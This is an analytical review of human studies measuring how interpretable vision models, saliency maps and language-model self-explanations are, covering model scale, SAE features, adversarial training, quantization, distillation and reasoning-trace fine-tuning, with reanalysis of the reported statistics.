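The human evidence on vision model size and training is much better than the evidence on SAE sparsity. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine image classifiers and collected over 130,000 responses about 767 of their units.

There were two reasons to expect larger models to be easier to understand. A small network may have to represent several unrelated patterns with the same unit (superposition), while a larger network has room to give each pattern its own unit. Models trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features people recognise.

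### Choosing between two images

In each trial, people saw nine photographs that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They also saw two new photographs and had to pick the one that activated the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In another version, the 18 examples were synthetic images that an algorithm generated to produce extreme activations.

The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some differed mainly in training. One ResNet-50 was trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, another on 400 million images, and a third was trained to resist inputs designed to mislead it. Zimmermann and colleagues picked 84 units at random from each model, and 30 people judged each unit.

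With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, and few of the differences between models were significant. People did no better with any newer model than with GoogLeNet, and somewhat worse with ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. The models' own accuracy on ImageNet varied much more, from about 60% to 85%. The researchers chose the number of units to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, the smallest they considered relevant in practice, so their result is good evidence against a large benefit from scale but can't rule out a small one.

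The 80% also applies only to extreme cases, because the new photographs were among those that activated the unit most and least. When the researchers repeated the test on two of the models with less extreme photographs, scores dropped sharply, even when the stronger photograph came from the 99th percentile of activations. With synthetic examples, scores fell almost to chance. People had evidently learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most without learning much about how it responds to other images.

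*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, a follow-up study by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, replaced the human judges with a model of image similarity, which did the same task for more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. For the original models, the average scores correlated with the human ones at 0.98. The method also predicted which untested units people would find easy or hard, and a new experiment with 236 people confirmed these predictions. Across the 835 models, more accurate classifiers tended to have units harder to understand, and the same trend appeared during training.

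### Scores with uninformative examples

People can do well on this task without knowing what the unit responds to. For example, if the photographs that activate it least all show corn, and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, people can rule that one out and pick the other.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps. They repeated the task for two of the nine models, replacing the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These reveal almost nothing about what activates the unit, so people who relied on them should have scored 50%. Participants actually scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 people) and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (46 people). As with the random charts in the Airbnb study, the chance baseline from uninformative examples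 differed between conditions.

In the original study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 had scored 80%. Subtracting the measured baselines gives

ResNet-50: 83 − 60.0 = 23.0 points

ViT-B/32: 80 − 53.6 = 26.4 points

The order reverses, and the vision transformer is now 3.4 points ahead. (Colin and colleagues give its margin as 27 points, probably because they started from an unrounded score.)

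Subtraction isn't the only way to correct for a baseline, though. A model with a baseline of 60% can gain at most 40 points, while one with a baseline of 53.6% can gain 46.4. Suppose people understand a share u of the units and get those right, and for the others they do only as well as with uninformative examples. Then

score = u + (1 − u) × baseline

which gives

u = (score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

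The two models are about equal on this measure, at 57.5% (23.0 ÷ 40.0) for ResNet-50 and 56.9% (26.4 ÷ 46.4) for ViT-B/32.

The 3.4-point lead could also be due to chance. If scores for individual units have a standard deviation of 15 points, as in Zimmermann and colleagues' pilot study, the lead has a standard error of nearly 3 points. So the control experiment removes the evidence that ResNet-50 is easier to understand, but it doesn't show that ViT-B/32 is. Nobody has measured the baselines of the other seven models, so their order is uncertain too.

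The automated score has the same weakness. It compares each new photograph with both sets of examples and computes

evidence = (similarity of A to the strong examples − similarity of A to the weak ones) − (the same difference for B)

where A is the correct photograph and B the wrong one. If the strong examples are uninformative, A and B will be about equally similar to them and those terms cancel. The evidence still favours A whenever B looks more like the weak examples. Some of the trend across 835 models could therefore reflect how easy it is to rule out the wrong photograph. A correlation of 0.98 with human scores is no defence, because the human scores contain the same error.

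### Single units or combinations of units

Comparisons between models also depend on which parts of each model people judge. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested 481 people on two older networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. One group judged single neurons, and the other judged features from a learned dictionary, each a combination of neurons. To match a feature to a neuron, the researchers took the 300 photographs that activated the neuron most, learned ten features from the activations in its layer, and chose the one that was most often the strongest.

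People again chose between two images, with a control to reduce how often they could answer by ruling one out. They did better with dictionary features than with neurons, especially in deeper layers. ResNet50 was easier to understand than VGG16 only when people judged dictionary features. ResNet50's features were spread over more neurons, which suggests more superposition, so testing single neurons puts it at a greater disadvantage.

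A test of neurons alone would have missed the difference between the networks. This comparison covers only two networks, so it doesn't show how often the choice of what to test matters. But it raises a doubt about Zimmermann and colleagues' study, which tested only single units. Scale might have made the patterns inside a model clearer without making individual neurons clearer.

### Pointing to a feature and describing it

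In their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two tasks that people could not solve by ruling out a wrong option. They trained an SAE on each model and showed people one feature at a time, using a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heat maps of where it responded in those photographs. One group then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. Another group described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

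The researchers scored each click against a heat map of the new photograph. They made the map with RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image and records how the feature's response changes. Let p be the share of pixels with a value no higher than the clicked one, and let m be the same share for the map's average value. The score, which they call localizability, is

s = 0.5 × p ÷ m, if p is less than m

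s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) ÷ (1 − m), otherwise

A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, and a click on the highest value scores 1. Suppose a feature responds in one small area, so that 80% of pixels are below average. A click at the 90th percentile then scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.75. If the response is more spread out and only 50% of pixels are below average, a click at the same percentile scores 0.9.

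Colin and colleagues call this score "chance-anchored", but random clicking doesn't always average 0.5. A random click is below average with probability m and then scores 0.25 on average. Otherwise it scores 0.75 on average, so the expected score is

0.25 × m + 0.75 × (1 − m) = 0.75 − 0.5 × m

This is 0.5 for the spread-out feature but only 0.35 for the concentrated one. People who don't understand a feature also probably won't click at random. They may click on the main object, which will often be right. Showing uninformative examples, as in the control experiment, would have measured each model's real baseline, which the formula only assumes.

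Colin and colleagues scored the written descriptions on plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how well a description matches close-up crops of the photographs that activate the feature most strongly, as measured by CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Despite its name, this score doesn't involve anyone's opinion of the description. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

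### Supervised and foundation models

The study compared six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled images (supervised training). The other four are foundation models, trained for general use on large collections of images. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions. All except ViT-S are about the same size.

After quality checks, the researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The table gives each model's results, with localizability multiplied by 100.

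| Model | Learned from | Localizability | Description match | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

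ViT-B did better than every foundation model on both tasks. The description scores differ less than the localizability scores, but descriptions paired with the wrong features would average about 0.19, so the whole range above chance is small. Scoring with CLIP could also bias a comparison that includes CLIP. The researchers repeated the scoring with six other models, and among the five compared models of similar size, ViT-B always came first and SigLIP last.

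People's confidence was a poor guide to their performance. DINOv2 had the highest average confidence but the lowest localizability and agreement. The differences in confidence were small, though, with all the averages within 0.3 points of each other.

The larger supervised model scored 5.7 points higher than the smaller one on pointing. This is weak evidence about the effect of scale, because it comes from only one pair of models and their scores for description match were almost equal.

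### Why some features are easier to find

Colin and colleagues looked for properties of the models that go with these scores. The strongest was how local a model's features are, meaning how far their responses are concentrated in a small part of the image. For a heat map with n pixels, they measured this as

H = (√n − sum of the values ÷ √(sum of the squared values)) ÷ (√n − 1)

H is 0 if the feature responds equally everywhere and 1 if it responds at a single pixel. Across the six models, H had a rank correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with description match and 0.82 with agreement. This makes sense, because people can more easily point to or name what a feature responds to when it responds only to a wheel than when it responds to half of a street scene.

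The correlation with localizability is partly a result of the method, since both numbers come from RISE heat maps. The description match also uses RISE to choose the crops. Agreement between descriptions is more independent, but its correlation was only just significant (p = 0.048).

Six models are too few to settle the question. The researchers tested 11 properties against three scores, and a Bonferroni correction for these 33 correlations would require a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 33 ≈ 0.0015. Six models can be ranked in 720 different orders, so two rankings would match perfectly or be exactly reversed by chance with a probability of 2 ÷ 720 ≈ 0.0028. This is above the threshold, so no rank correlation among six models could pass. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how concentrated a unit's activation was and how well people understood it. They compared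 individual units using a different task, so the findings don't directly contradict each other.

The same problem affects the claim that a model's abilities and its interpretability are unrelated. The rank correlations with ImageNet accuracy were −0.48 for localizability and −0.60 for description match, and for image segmentation they were −0.54 and −0.77. None was significant, but all were negative, as in the automated study of 835 models. The data fit a moderate trade-off about as well as they fit no relationship.

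DINOv3 suggests that any trade-off may be avoidable. It is one of the most capable of the six models, its training explicitly encourages local features, and its localizability is 8.6 points higher than DINOv2's. Testing whether the training objective caused this difference would require training otherwise identical models with and without that objective.

### Limits of the six-model comparison

The study used one copy of each model, so it can't separate the effect of the training method from random variation between training runs. It also examined only the final representation of each model, although the 2024 experiments suggest that the layer matters.

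The researchers checked whether the SAE features depended on the random seed by training a second SAE on each model with a different seed. They counted a feature as stable if the second SAE had one pointing in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.5, which is a fairly loose criterion that allows angles of up to 60 degrees. The share of stable features ranged from 50% for CLIP to 84% for DINOv2. Leaving out the unstable features changed localizability by at most 3.3 points, and only CLIP and DINOv3 swapped places in the ranking. This is reassuring, although nobody judged the features of the second SAEs.

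Every SAE had the same sparsity, with 38 features active at once, and a dictionary ten times as large as the model's representation. But the SAE for ViT-B accounted for only about 72% of the variation in the model's activations, compared with 90% for SigLIP. Colin and colleagues argue that differences in reconstruction can't explain the results, because the SAEs for ViT-S and ViT-B reconstructed their models equally well and yet the models' localizability differs. However, the three models with the worst reconstruction also have the highest localizability, and the rank correlation between the two measures across all six models is −0.77. If the patterns an SAE leaves out are harder to understand, ViT-B may look clearer than it is. Testing several sparsity levels for each model would show whether the order of the models depends on the sparsity chosen.

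The order also depends on how the researchers scored the clicks. When they replaced RISE with HSIC, another heat-map method, ViT-B stayed first with 73.8, but its lead over DINOv3 fell from 6.4 points to 1.4. ViT-S dropped below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that ViT-B's features are easier to find than those of DINOv2 and SigLIP, but much weaker that supervised models in general beat foundation models.

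The large number of features is a strength of the study. People saw between 545 and 1,305 different features per model, chosen because they were important for classifying a shared set of 559 photographs. A pilot with 80 DINOv2 neurons showed that testing more units was a better use of the budget than testing each one more often. The average score from a random 30 of the 80 units had a standard deviation of 0.014. With all 80 units but only one image and three trials for each, the standard deviation was 0.028.

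The pilot probably understates how many features are needed. With 60 units the standard deviation was only 0.006, but a sample of 60 from a pool of 80 can't differ much from the whole pool. Judging by the smaller samples, individual units varied by about 0.1, so 60 units from a population of thousands would give a standard error of 0.1 ÷ √60 ≈ 0.013.

### Saliency maps under three kinds of training

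People's ratings of saliency maps can also differ with the kind of training. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared three training regimes. Natural training adjusts the network to reduce its errors on ordinary images. Adversarial training first searches for a small change to each image that makes the network's error as large as possible, then trains the network on the altered image:

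minimise over the weights: average of [maximum over δ of loss(image + δ)]

No pixel may change by more than a set amount, which was 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale for the images people later rated. The third regime is the same but adds a smoothing block near the start of the network. This block blurs the network's internal maps of the image, mixes them and adds the result to the unblurred originals.

The saliency maps were plain gradients, which show how much the score for the predicted class would change if each pixel changed slightly. Bhusal and colleagues explain why training matters with a one-layer model, f(x) = H(w · x), where w holds the weights and H is a smooth function. If an image changes slightly from x to x′,

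change in the map ≤ (largest curvature of H) × |w|² × |x′ − x|

A network whose output curves sharply can therefore have very different maps for nearly identical images. Training that reduces this curvature should make the maps more stable. Real networks have many layers, so this reasoning motivates such training but does not prove that it works.

The raters were 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. They judged maps for 20 small images, ten of clothing (from FMNIST) and ten from CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs. For each image they saw a map from each of the three networks, in random order and without knowing which network produced which map. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. At the end they saw the three maps side by side and chose the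 easiest to understand. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for clothing and the second for CIFAR-10.

| | Natural | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated sufficiency | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Rated trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 89.9%, 90.9% | 79.9%, 80.5% | 80.3%, 80.8% |
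| Accuracy on adversarial images | 9.5%, 4.8% | 67.7%, 54.3% | 66.8%, 53.9% |
| Sparsity of the maps (0 to 1) | 0.54, 0.49 | 0.74, 0.68 | 0.73, 0.67 |
| Output-side instability (lower is better) | 11.03, 2.33 | 13.12, 2.55 | 11.77, 2.54 |
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | 0.22, 0.20 | 0.21, 0.23 | 0.23, 0.24 |

Adversarial training raised both ratings by about a point, a large change on a five-point scale, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by about ten percentage points. The students thus placed more trust in classifications from a network that was wrong about twice as often on ordinary images. Their trust may have been justified if they cared about adversarial images, but they could not have learned from a saliency map how the network handles those.

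The ratings rose with sparsity, which measures how much a map concentrates on a few pixels. Faithfulness, which the researchers tested by removing the most important pixels, hardly changed, and the three networks' scores differed by at most 0.04. Students described the natural maps as "too noisy" and said the smoothed ones matched the object better. These comments are about plausibility, and the ratings probably are too.

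Bhusal and colleagues attribute the success of smoothing to greater stability, meaning that a map changes less when the image changes slightly. When they added noise to the image, adversarial training made maps more stable, and smoothing helped further. But on the output-side measure, which divides the relative change in the map by the change in the network's outputs, the best-rated maps were less stable than the worst-rated ones. For CIFAR-10, smoothing improved this measure only from 2.55 to 2.54.

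The output-side measure may be misleading, however. It divides the change in the map by the change in the network's outputs, so if adversarial training makes the outputs steadier, the result goes up even if the map changes no more than before. It also divides each pixel's change by the pixel's original importance, which inflates the result for sparse maps with many values near zero. In any case, the students saw one map per image from each network, so they couldn't have observed whether it would change.

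The benefit of smoothing is much less certain than the benefit of adversarial training. Smoothing raised sufficiency by 0.34 points and trust by only 0.06. The reported p-values are tiny, but the researchers trained only one network per regime for each dataset, so these small gains could come from lucky training runs. The students clearly preferred the smoothed maps when they saw all three together, which is better evidence that the difference was visible.

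Adversarial training had a similar effect in Zimmermann and colleagues' 2023 study. With synthetic examples, people did significantly better on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one. Researchers generate those images by following gradients, which the saliency maps also show. Adversarial training probably makes gradients look cleaner, which would help with both kinds of picture. People may not understand the model better in other ways, though, and photographs still helped them far more than synthetic images did.

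### Maps from the wrong model

An older experiment found that people barely reacted to saliency maps unrelated to the model's prediction. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 online workers to guess people's ages from photographs. Most also saw a model's guess, and some saw a saliency map with it. The model's guesses all came from one reasonably accurate model, but the maps came from three sources.

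Sound maps came from the model that made the guess and mostly highlighted the eyes and the lines on the face. Spurious maps came from a second model, trained on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age, and often highlighted the background as well as the face. Random maps were blobs near the edge of the picture. The second model's error on its altered photographs (4.58 years) was slightly lower than the first model's error on normal ones (5.24 years), so accuracy alone would not have revealed the fault.

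Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the model's. The table compares people who saw a map with people who saw none. Each number is how much further the first group's guesses were from the model's, after adjusting for differences between people and between photographs. A negative number means that people who saw a map trusted the model more.

| What people saw | Average error (years) | Extra distance from the model's guess (years) | Rating of the maps (1 to 7) |
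|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | | |
| Model's guess | 8.4 | 0 | |
| Guess and sound map | 8.0 | −0.4 | 5.37 |
| Guess and spurious map | 8.5 | +0.5 | 5.05 |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 | +0.5 | 4.71 |

Seeing the model's guess helped, but adding a map made no significant difference to accuracy or trust, whatever the map's source. The differences were in the hoped-for direction, and the study had enough people to reliably detect only a difference of about one year or more, so it could have missed a smaller effect. For random maps, the data are compatible with a loss of trust of up to 1.5 years, so the results don't show that people ignored the maps completely.

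The workers' comments suggest that many of them noticed the fault but gave it little weight. One wrote that the model did a poor job of finding the face but that the ages sounded mostly right, so they went along with it. Workers could judge the age guess by looking at the photograph, so the map added little.

The ratings were a little more sensitive than the behaviour. Random maps scored 0.66 points below sound ones, but their average was still above the middle of the scale. The wording may have raised their scores, because participants rated both how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable in a single question. A map that highlights a wall can be easy to understand without being a reasonable explanation.

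Training changed ratings by a point on a five-point scale in one study, while maps from a faulty model lowered ratings by only 0.32 points on a seven-point scale in the other. One likely reason for the difference is that the students saw maps from all three networks, while each online worker saw only one kind. Someone who has seen only maps of the background may assume such maps normally look like that. The students also had experience of computer vision and only had to judge the maps, whereas the workers were trying to guess ages and had a more useful aid.

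The studies also changed different properties of the maps. Adversarial training made the maps look cleaner while their faithfulness stayed about the same. In the age experiment, the maps kept the same colours and general style but differed in whether they described the model behind the guess. People can see a change in appearance, but they can detect that a map doesn't describe the model only if the highlighted areas look wrong for the task. They would probably not have noticed a faulty model that highlighted the eyes.

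This matters for anyone who retrains a model and asks a new group of users to rate its explanations. Suppose the new training data contain a spurious cue and the average rating falls from 5.37 to 5.05. With about 83 people in each group, as in the age experiment, and a standard deviation of 1.4 points, which is an assumption, the difference would have a standard error of

1.4 × √(2 ÷ 83) ≈ 0.22

A drop of 0.32 would not be significant, so the developers could easily report that the ratings were stable. Showing the old and new maps to the same people would give them a better chance of noticing that the model had started to rely on the wall.

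## Compressed, distilled and steered language models

Because self-explanations come from the language model itself, compressing or fine-tuning the model may change how it reaches an answer, how well it writes about the answer, or both, and raters see only the writing. A saliency map comes from a separate method, which researchers can keep fixed when they retrain the model.

### Storing the weights less precisely

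Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision, which makes the model smaller and faster to run. The usual methods need no retraining. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) had 48 native English speakers rate self-explanations from Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024. They used models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, each at full precision and in three quantized versions. Two of these versions used GPTQ, at 4 and 8 bits, which chooses which weights to round so that the output changes least. The third used AWQ, which protects the weights that most affect the model's activations.

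The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, a sentence saying that a church has cracks in its ceiling neither follows from nor contradicts one saying that a choir is singing there. Participants rated two kinds of self-explanation. One was a reasoning trace, which the model wrote after the instruction "Let's think step by step". The other was a counterfactual, a small edit to the first sentence that should change the model's answer.

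Each person rated 15 explanations from 1 to 5 on trustworthiness (whether people can rely on the explanation) and coherence (whether it is clear and captures the reasons). The raters agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement statistic similar to kappa) of 0.71 for traces and 0.64 for counterfactuals. The table gives the average ratings.

| Model | Version | Trust: trace | Trust: counterfactual | Coherence: trace | Coherence: counterfactual |
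|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Full | 3.47 | 3.90 | 3.22 | 3.40 |
| 7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 3.06 | 3.20 | 3.14 | 2.84 |
| 7B | GPTQ, 8-bit | 2.96 | 3.26 | 2.63 | 2.86 |
| 7B | AWQ | 2.98 | 2.69 | 2.96 | 2.49 |
| 32B | Full | 3.41 | 3.50 | 3.41 | 3.21 |
| 32B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 3.32 | 3.25 | 3.60 | 2.96 |
| 32B | GPTQ, 8-bit | 3.51 | 3.45 | 3.00 | 3.26 |
| 32B | AWQ | 2.55 | 3.26 | 2.47 | 3.26 |
| 72B | Full | 3.38 | 4.30 | 3.50 | 4.30 |
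| 72B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 3.21 | 3.04 | 3.23 | 2.61 |
| 72B | GPTQ, 8-bit | 2.97 | 2.92 | 2.86 | 3.02 |
| 72B | AWQ | 2.92 | 3.40 | 3.71 | 3.37 |

Quantized versions scored lower than the full model in 31 of 36 comparisons. Lower accuracy can't explain much of this, because each quantized version was within about two percentage points of the full model's accuracy on this task. Model size made little difference to the traces, and at full precision people trusted the 72B model's no more than the 7B model's.

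Wang and colleagues report that quantization lowered ratings by up to 8.5%, but by only 1.3% for counterfactuals. The table supports the first figure but not the second. Ratings of traces fell by an average of 0.34 points, which is 8.5% of the scale's four-point range. By the same calculation, ratings of counterfactuals fell by about 0.7 points, or 18%. The 1.3% may describe a different set of measures, but the published ratings give no reason to think that quantization harms counterfactuals less than traces.

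The size of both drops is uncertain. With 12 model versions and two kinds of explanation, there are 24 combinations, and 48 people work out at exactly two per combination. If each person rated only one combination, a strict pair of raters could make a version look worse than it is. Suppose people's strictness varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Six people would then have rated the full models' traces and 18 the quantized models' traces, so the difference would have a standard error of

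0.5 × √(1/6 + 1/18) ≈ 0.24

The drop for traces is only 1.4 times the error, while the drop for counterfactuals is about three times the error. People rated the traces of the 8-bit GPTQ versions lower than those of the 4-bit versions in five of six comparisons, which also suggests noise, because an 8-bit model should behave more like the original than a 4-bit one does.

"Trustworthy" also had a rather narrow meaning for the counterfactuals, because the instructions told participants to judge only the quality of the edited sentence, not whether the edit changed the model's answer. An edit must change the answer to be a correct explanation, and on this task only about 60% to 70% of edits did, with or without quantization.

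### What the automatic tests found

The automatic tests covered six models, including two from the Llama 3 family, and showed smaller effects. Explanation quality, measured for instance by similarity to human-written explanations, fell by up to 4.4%, and faithfulness by up to 3.9%.

One faithfulness test adds a misleading hint to the question, such as a suggested answer. A trace counts as unfaithful if the hint changes the model's answer but the trace doesn't mention the hint. Wang and colleagues found that the share of faithful traces fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points, but the drop would be about 1.6 points without the 4-bit GPTQ version of the 14B model. For that version, the share fell from 90% to 42% on the sentence task and by similar amounts on two others.

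Other measures did not reveal this failure. On the sentence task, that version's accuracy rose from 69.5% to 78.5%, and its automatic quality scores hardly changed. A second faithfulness measure, which compares the parts of the input that influence the answer with those that influence the trace, improved. A model that ignores hints passes the first test whatever it writes, so the quantized model may simply have started to follow them. The researchers left the 14B model out of the user study because it performed poorly even at full precision, so there are no human ratings for this version.

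More individual verdicts changed than the averages show. Across all models and tasks, 8.5% of traces went from faithful to unfaithful after quantization and 4.7% went from unfaithful to faithful, so about 13% of verdicts changed while the faithful share fell by less than 4 points.

AWQ preserved automatic quality best, but people rated its traces less trustworthy than those of the two GPTQ versions, with an average of 2.8 compared with 3.1 and 3.2. With so few raters, this order could be due to chance.

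### Judges that agree with each other

Wang and colleagues had three language models, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B, rate the same explanations. For traces, the judges mostly agreed with one another. All three gave fairly similar coherence ratings. On trustworthiness, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS had a correlation of 0.86 across the 12 model versions, but Gemma's ratings had almost no relation to those of the other two. For counterfactuals, the judges mostly disagreed among themselves as well.

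None of the judges' ratings correlated significantly with people's. People gave the full-precision 72B model's counterfactuals 4.30 for trustworthiness, the highest rating in the study, while DeepSeek-R1 gave them 2.20, its second-lowest. On average, DeepSeek-R1 rated the quantized models' counterfactuals higher than those of the original models.

The trace results are only limited evidence against the judges. With 12 versions, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant, and the two highest were 0.51 and 0.50. The human averages were also noisy, which lowers any correlation with them. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS both gave their lowest trace ratings to the 32B model with AWQ, as did the human raters. DeepSeek-R1 rated all the other versions above 4.7 out of 5 for trustworthiness, which left little room to distinguish them. These judges might detect a badly damaged model, but they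 can't be relied on to detect a moderate decline.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the judges rely on surface features such as fluency and length. If so, agreement between judges shows only that they have the same preferences, and adding a fourth judge wouldn't help.

### Training a small model on a large one's explanations

In distillation, a large "teacher" model produces training data for a smaller "student". The student may learn to give the teacher's answers without learning why they are right. *Honey, I Shrunk the Language Model* (Hendriks, Spitzer and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of training students to answer multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The teacher was LLaMA-2-13B, and the students were T5 models with 220 or 770 million parameters.

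Multitask training teaches the student to answer and to explain as two separate tasks, and minimises

error in the answers + error in the explanations

Counterfactual training teaches the student to answer and explain correctly when it sees only the question, and to give a wrong answer when it also sees an explanation that supports that answer. This is meant to make its answers depend on its explanations. The third student had both kinds of training. The fourth did too, but it learned from better explanations, because the teacher had first criticised and rewritten its own.

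In the study, 117 people each rated 12 explanations, three from each kind of student. They used five-point scales for plausibility, understandability, completeness, satisfaction and contrastiveness (how well an explanation justifies one answer over the others). The table compares each student with the one that had only counterfactual training. "Rated quality" is the average of the five ratings, and accuracy is in percentage points.

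| Training | Rated quality | Accuracy, 220M student | Accuracy, 770M student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multitask | +0.14 | +12.7 | +6.2 |
| Both | +0.11 | +7.9 | +6.5 |
| Both, with rewritten explanations | +0.28 | +10.3 | +4.3 |

Only completeness and contrastiveness differed significantly between the students. The fourth student did best on both, but the effects were small. A randomly chosen contrastiveness rating of the fourth student would be higher than one of the counterfactual student about 60% of the time, counting ties as half. At the larger size, the fourth student was about two points less accurate than the student with multitask training alone.

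Differences between raters were larger than differences between students. Participants in the United States gave ratings about half a point lower than those in the United Kingdom, and people with a university degree rated about a third of a point lower than those whose highest qualification was A-levels or similar. The American estimate comes from very few people, since 104 of the 117 participants lived in the United Kingdom. But a developer who tested one student with British raters and the next with Americans could easily think the explanations had changed when only the raters had.

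The small number of explanations may be a bigger weakness. If everyone saw the same 12, each training method is represented by three texts, and one unusually good explanation could produce a difference of 0.28. Hendriks and colleagues also report 1,404 rated explanations but list 1,114 in their significance tests.

### What correct answers leave out

Hendriks and colleagues showed raters only questions that the student model had answered correctly, because they wanted ratings of the explanations and not of the answers. This prevents a less accurate student from losing points for its mistakes. But it also removes more of the least accurate student's work, so its remaining explanations may come from easier questions, which would make the comparison less fair.

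The more serious loss concerns counterfactual training, which aims to tie the answer to the explanation so that bad reasoning leads visibly to a bad answer. If it works, a user should be able to spot a wrong answer by reading the explanation. The study showed raters no wrong answers, so it couldn't test this and left out the cases where the training was most likely to help. A fairer test would show people equal numbers of right and wrong answers and ask them which were which.

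Nobody rated the teacher's own explanations either, so the study can compare distillation methods but can't show whether people would notice that a model had been distilled.

### Fine-tuning on different kinds of reasoning trace

Fine-tuning a model on examples that include reasoning traces teaches it to write similar traces before its answers. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked whether the traces that train the most accurate models are also the ones people find easiest to follow.

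The questions were about overlapping periods of time, such as which post a politician held while also sitting in the European Parliament. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, produced the first kind of trace. GPT-4o-mini turned these traces into summaries and after-the-fact explanations. A simple program wrote the fourth kind from the known solution. For the question about the politician, R1's trace is about 300 words long, compares two possible answers and dismisses some of the facts as possible errors. The program's two-sentence trace names the time relation ("during") and quotes the fact that answers the question.

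The researchers fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on each kind of trace. R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the models, and the program's traces did worst of the four kinds.

Each of four groups of 25 people saw one kind of trace, with five questions and answers. After each question, they rated six statements about the trace on a five-point scale, and at the end they rated the mental workload.

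| | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand the model's conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| No major gaps in the reasoning | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Consistent with the given facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Average of all six statements | 3.40 | 4.48 | 4.28 | 4.77 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
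| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

R1's traces had the worst rating on every row. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), by the same three researchers, reports the same ratings, so the two papers describe one study rather than a finding and its replication. The second paper mentions 125 participants in one place and 100 elsewhere, but both papers give ratings for the same four kinds of trace.

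The figures need some caution. Both papers call them medians, but they are probably averages, because the median of 25 whole-number answers has to be a whole number. The second paper also reports no significant difference in mental demand between R1's traces and either the summaries or the explanations, which is hard to reconcile with averages of 4.65, 2.87 and 2.92 on a five-point scale. The interpretability ratings don't have this inconsistency, and they differ by over a point for most statements.

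### Readability and completeness

Bhambri and colleagues describe two of the statements, about gaps and about consistency with the facts, as measures of faithfulness. Neither statement is about whether the trace matches what the model computed, which participants had no way of knowing. The ratings seem to measure how easy the text is to read. A summary must leave out some of the reasoning, yet participants thought the summaries had fewer gaps than the full traces. They rated the program's two-sentence traces the most complete, although these skip every comparison of dates.

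It is also unclear how far the ratings apply to the fine-tuned models' own traces. Small models fine-tuned on the program's traces often produce incorrect ones. On the test questions, Qwen3-1.7B named the right time relation only 47% of the time, and Llama-3.2-1B 39%. People might be less impressed by clear two-sentence traces if most of them named the wrong relation.

Models didn't need to train on correct traces to give good answers. Qwen3-1.7B answered 52.9% of questions correctly after training on correct traces, 63.9% after training on traces with the wrong relation and the wrong facts, and 60.3% with no traces in training. The larger Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better with correct traces (82.0%) than with incorrect ones (79.3%). A plausible reason is that a small model learns the layout of the trace and the final answer without connecting the two.

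Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should train models on whatever traces work best and produce explanations for users separately. Users would find these explanations more pleasant to read. But a summary by a second model is one step further from the first model's computation, and better ratings won't show whether the summary left out anything important.

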